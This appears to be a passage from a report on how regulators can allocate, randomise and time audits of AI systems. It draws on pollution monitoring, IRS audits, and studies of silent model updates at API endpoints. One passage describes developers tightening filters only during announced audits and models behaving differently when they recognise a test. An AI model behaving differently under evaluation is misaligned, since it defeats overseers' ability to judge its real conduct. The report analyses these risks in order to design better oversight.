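| 10 | 0.5 | 20% | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Impossible | 0 |

When the penalty is 2 and detection is certain, a lottery over all 100 systems deters nobody, because each system has a 10 percent chance of being audited and deterrence requires 50 percent. It would be better to pick 20 systems and give each a 50 percent chance. A regulator should therefore spread its audits across as many systems as it can while keeping each one's chance of audit high enough, given the penalty, to deter.

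Choosing those 20 is another knapsack problem. Each item's value is the harm that the developer's compliance would prevent, and its cost is the price of an audit times the probability needed to deter the developer, or *c<sub>i</sub>S<sub>i</sub>*/(*d<sub>i</sub>F<sub>i</sub>*). If an audit costs $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of one is enough, deterring that developer costs $50,000 on average.

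If every developer complies, the audits find nothing, and somebody will propose cancelling them. Suppose the auditors decide each year whether an audit is worth its cost *c*, and catching a violator is worth *b* to them. At equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, developers skip the work a share *c*/*b* of the time and auditors visit with probability *S*/*F*. Doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 therefore halves the audit probability to 5 percent but leaves the rate of violations unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties" and cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties did reduce inspection, though offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. An audit body can avoid the problem by committing in advance to a number of audits and holding the random draw regardless of what last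 year's audits found.

### Small penalties and hidden faults

Real penalties may be too small for random audits to deter providers. The AI Office can fine a provider at most 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. If a provider with a turnover of €10 billion saves €20 million by skipping safety work, the largest fine is €300 million, and a 7 percent chance of an audit is enough to deter it. With the same saving and a turnover of €1 billion, the largest fine is €30 million, and the chance of an audit has to be 67 percent. Both percentages assume the maximum fine and certain detection. When the auditor is private, the penalty *F* is only what the provider loses from bad publicity or a lost contract.

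Inspections may achieve little without serious consequences. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in India, run with a state environmental regulator, that increased inspections at a random set of industrial plants. These plants became more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters or impose costly penalties, and the plants' compliance rose only marginally. Because the extra inspections didn't find more of the worst offenders, the result is also a warning about choosing inspections at random.

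Repeated audits make detection more likely. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices a fault in a checked control 80 percent of the time. The chance of finding a given fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percent in one audit and 1 − 0.68<sup>3</sup>, or about 69 percent, over three. The book concludes that better detection matters more than additional auditors. In the formula, however, doubling the number of controls checked helps as much as doubling the detection rate, so the advice depends on which is cheaper. The formula also treats the three audits as independent, but auditors who use the same weak test every year will miss the same fault each time.

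A regulator can also deter first offences without raising fines by watching offenders more closely afterwards. The US Environmental Protection Agency does this with plants that repeatedly break air pollution rules. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that ending this practice would raise pollution damage by 164 percent if fines stayed the same. The figure comes from a model of how plants decide to invest, so it is less certain than an experimental result. Still, a developer's audit record seems a better reason to raise its chance of an audit than a small difference in benchmark scores.

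### Inspections that everyone can see coming

Deterrence also depends on whether developers know when the auditors will come. Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides a natural test. Many EPA sites measured fine particles only one day in six, on dates the agency published a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite images to examine pollution on the other five days.

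Particle pollution around these sites was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap rose to more than 7 percent when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and it was almost zero when the county's air had been good. It disappeared when a monitor was retired, and there was no gap around sites with daily monitoring. Local governments seem to have contributed, since they were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air quality warning on a monitored day.

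The average effect is small, but the increase near the limit is what one would expect if polluters and officials were avoiding penalties. According to Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), a later review by the EPA's inspector general found that fine-particle pollution was 9 percent higher on average when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off, but also 4 percent higher when monitors that normally run daily were off. Daily monitors have no fixed off-days to plan around, so some of the 9 percent probably has another cause.

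AI products are easier to adjust temporarily than factories are. A developer that expects auditors in the second week of March could tighten its filters for that week, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently even if the developer changes nothing. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated repeated compliance audits and found that a firm that knew the audit dates always escaped detection, while firms that didn't know them never did. An audit body should therefore publish the chance of an audit but keep the result of the draw private until work begins. This is difficult for a full audit, because the developer has to grant access, but easy for short tests through an ordinary customer account.

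### Learning about systems that nobody audits

Even if developers never reacted, auditing only the systems with the highest scores would leave the planner unable to check how well the score predicts faults. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have high scores, and auditors examine ten of those and find serious faults in five. Among the 80 systems with low scores, the share with serious faults might be 5 percent, which would make the score a very good indicator, or 50 percent, which would make it useless. The planner could not tell which from these audits, because none of them covered a low-scoring system.

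Statisticians call a related difficulty the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for the cases somebody selected. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) covers a version close to auditing, where a company releases changes to an AI product without a live trial if they score well enough on tests. The company can use results from past trials to predict how those changes will perform, but it can't check the prediction without trialing some of them. The proposed remedy is to run a live trial on a random fraction of the changes that scored well enough to skip one.

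The same remedy works for audits. Suppose the auditors also examine four of the 80 low-scoring systems, chosen at random, and one has a serious fault. Six of the 14 audited systems are then faulty, or 43 percent, but this overstates the fault rate because high-scoring systems were much more likely to be audited. Each audited high scorer represents two systems and each audited low scorer represents 20, so the better estimate is 5 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 30 faulty systems out of 100. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when scores trigger the audits, estimates that don't correct for this can remain wrong however many audits are done.

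Four audits are very few. The estimate would have been 10 with no faults among them and 50 with two.

### Tax audits by score and by lot

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run both random and targeted audits. It examines a random sample of roughly 15,000 tax returns a year, weighted to represent all taxpayers, and uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It also uses the results to train one of the scoring systems that select other returns for audit because they look suspicious.

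Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one audit programme could do both jobs. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they already knew what an audit of each return would find. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. It chose entirely at random in the first two years because it had no results to use yet.

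| Share of later audits chosen at random | Unpaid tax found | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $43.6 million | – |
| 10% | $41.3 million | −5% |
| 20% | $38.7 million | −11% |
| 40% | $33.1 million | −24% |
| All | $12.7 million | −71% |

Making a tenth of the audits random reduced the unpaid tax found by only about a twentieth, because the random audits still found some and replaced the least promising targeted ones. It also cut the bias in the estimate of average underpayment from 16.4 percent to 6.1 percent.

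However, the random audits didn't improve targeting enough to cover their cost. The program that always chose the highest predictions found the most money, although its lead over the 10 percent version was within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues think the program's prediction errors and the changing mix of returns gave it enough variety to learn from, and they warn that this might not hold in a larger population.

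They also designed a method that takes most of its audits from the top of the list and draws the rest by a lottery in which riskier returns have better chances. The lottery sets each return's chance of selection, so the results can be weighted as in the example above. One version found $41.5 million, and its estimates had a bias of only 0.4 percent. But their standard deviation was 31 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the simpler method with 10 percent random audits. An agency that publishes one estimate a year might reasonably prefer a small bias to that much noise.

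The simulation leaves out deterrence because the taxpayers had filed their returns years earlier and couldn't react. An AI audit also rarely produces a dollar figure, which makes it harder to learn from each result.

### How large a random reserve?

A random reserve is the part of the audit budget spent on systems chosen at random. Unlike a coverage floor, it doesn't guarantee any particular system an audit. Based on the tax results, reserving 10 percent of the budget is a sensible starting point, though it gives up perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the immediate value.

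A $10 million budget pays for 20 AI audits at $500,000 each, so the reserve would cover only two. If both found nothing, the share of faulty systems on the rest of the list could be as high as 78 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The same $1 million would pay for 100 short tests at $10,000 each. If none of those found a serious fault, the share would be below about 3 percent, at least for faults that a short test can detect. The reserve should therefore go mostly to short tests, with a full audit when a test finds something worrying.

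A reserve of this size is too small to deter anyone. If the ranking picks 18 systems from a list of 1,000, two random audits among the other 982 give each a 0.2 percent chance of being audited, and the penalty would have to be 491 times the saving. If the audit body wants deterrence as well as information, it has to move some of the main budget into a lottery. The obvious candidates are the systems in the middle of the ranking, where the scores can't distinguish one system from the next. The few systems that could do catastrophic damage should keep their guaranteed audits, because a high chance of compliance isn't good enough for them.

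### How quickly an audit goes out of date

Audited systems soon change, sometimes without notice, but both the ranking and the lottery treat an audit as a one-time event. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) for up to several months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities means that the model, or the software or hardware running it, has changed.

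They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, 58 percent of endpoints would change within a year of an audit. But the rate varied by provider, from none across OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at one hosting company. Nearly all the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed the details of a change, and many of the changes may have had no effect on safety. But the method would miss a new tool or a separate filter added to a product.

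*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines how such changes affect an audit's result. The audit asked models how much to invest in a start-up whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, GPT-4.1, still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000 per investment on identical prompts.

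The successors had the same preference, sometimes in a different form. DeepSeek's older model mostly gave elite founders more money, while its newer one funded them much more often and gave them only slightly more. An auditor who relied on the old report would have known that a bias existed but would have looked for it mainly in the amounts, not in how often founders were funded. The test covered only bias in one task, and serious safety faults may be more or less persistent. Facchini also found that providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, so none promised enough notice to keep an annual audit valid.

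### From a list to a timetable

Monitoring an endpoint hourly with Chauvin and colleagues' method costs about 14 cents a year. The method needs probabilities that only 23 percent of the endpoints they tried returned, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap method that works without them. An audit body could monitor every system on its list and send auditors back when something changes. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly thought that new evidence, not just a schedule, should prompt updates to risk models.

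If only updates triggered repeat audits, developers would control the timetable, since they decide when to update and could split a large change into many small ones. Some repeat audits should therefore be random.

A repeat visit needn't be a full audit. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends retesting in proportion to the stakes and to how little is known about the change. If a first audit costs $500,000 and a repeat costs $100,000, a $10 million budget covers 20 systems once or 16 twice.

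The planner then has to choose when to audit as well as which system to audit. Suppose auditing system A averts 100 units of harm if the last audit is completely out of date, and auditing B averts 40. A changes slowly, so a new audit *t* years after the last one averts 100(1 − *e*<sup>−0.2*t*</sup>) units, while B changes fast, so a new audit averts 40(1 − *e*<sup>−2*t*</sup>). Auditors have just examined both systems and can do one audit a year.

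| Year | Value of visiting A | Value of visiting B | Visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 35 | B |
| 2 | 33 | 35 | B |
| 3 | 45 | 35 | A |
| 4 | 18 | 39 | B |

A one-period ranking would put A first every time. Recalculating the values each year sends the auditors to B twice for every visit to A, even though A has more at stake. This rule is easy to follow but may not give the best timetable, because each visit changes the value of every later visit. To find the best timetable, the planner would have to compare whole sequences of visits, using rates of change that, for most products, nobody has measured.
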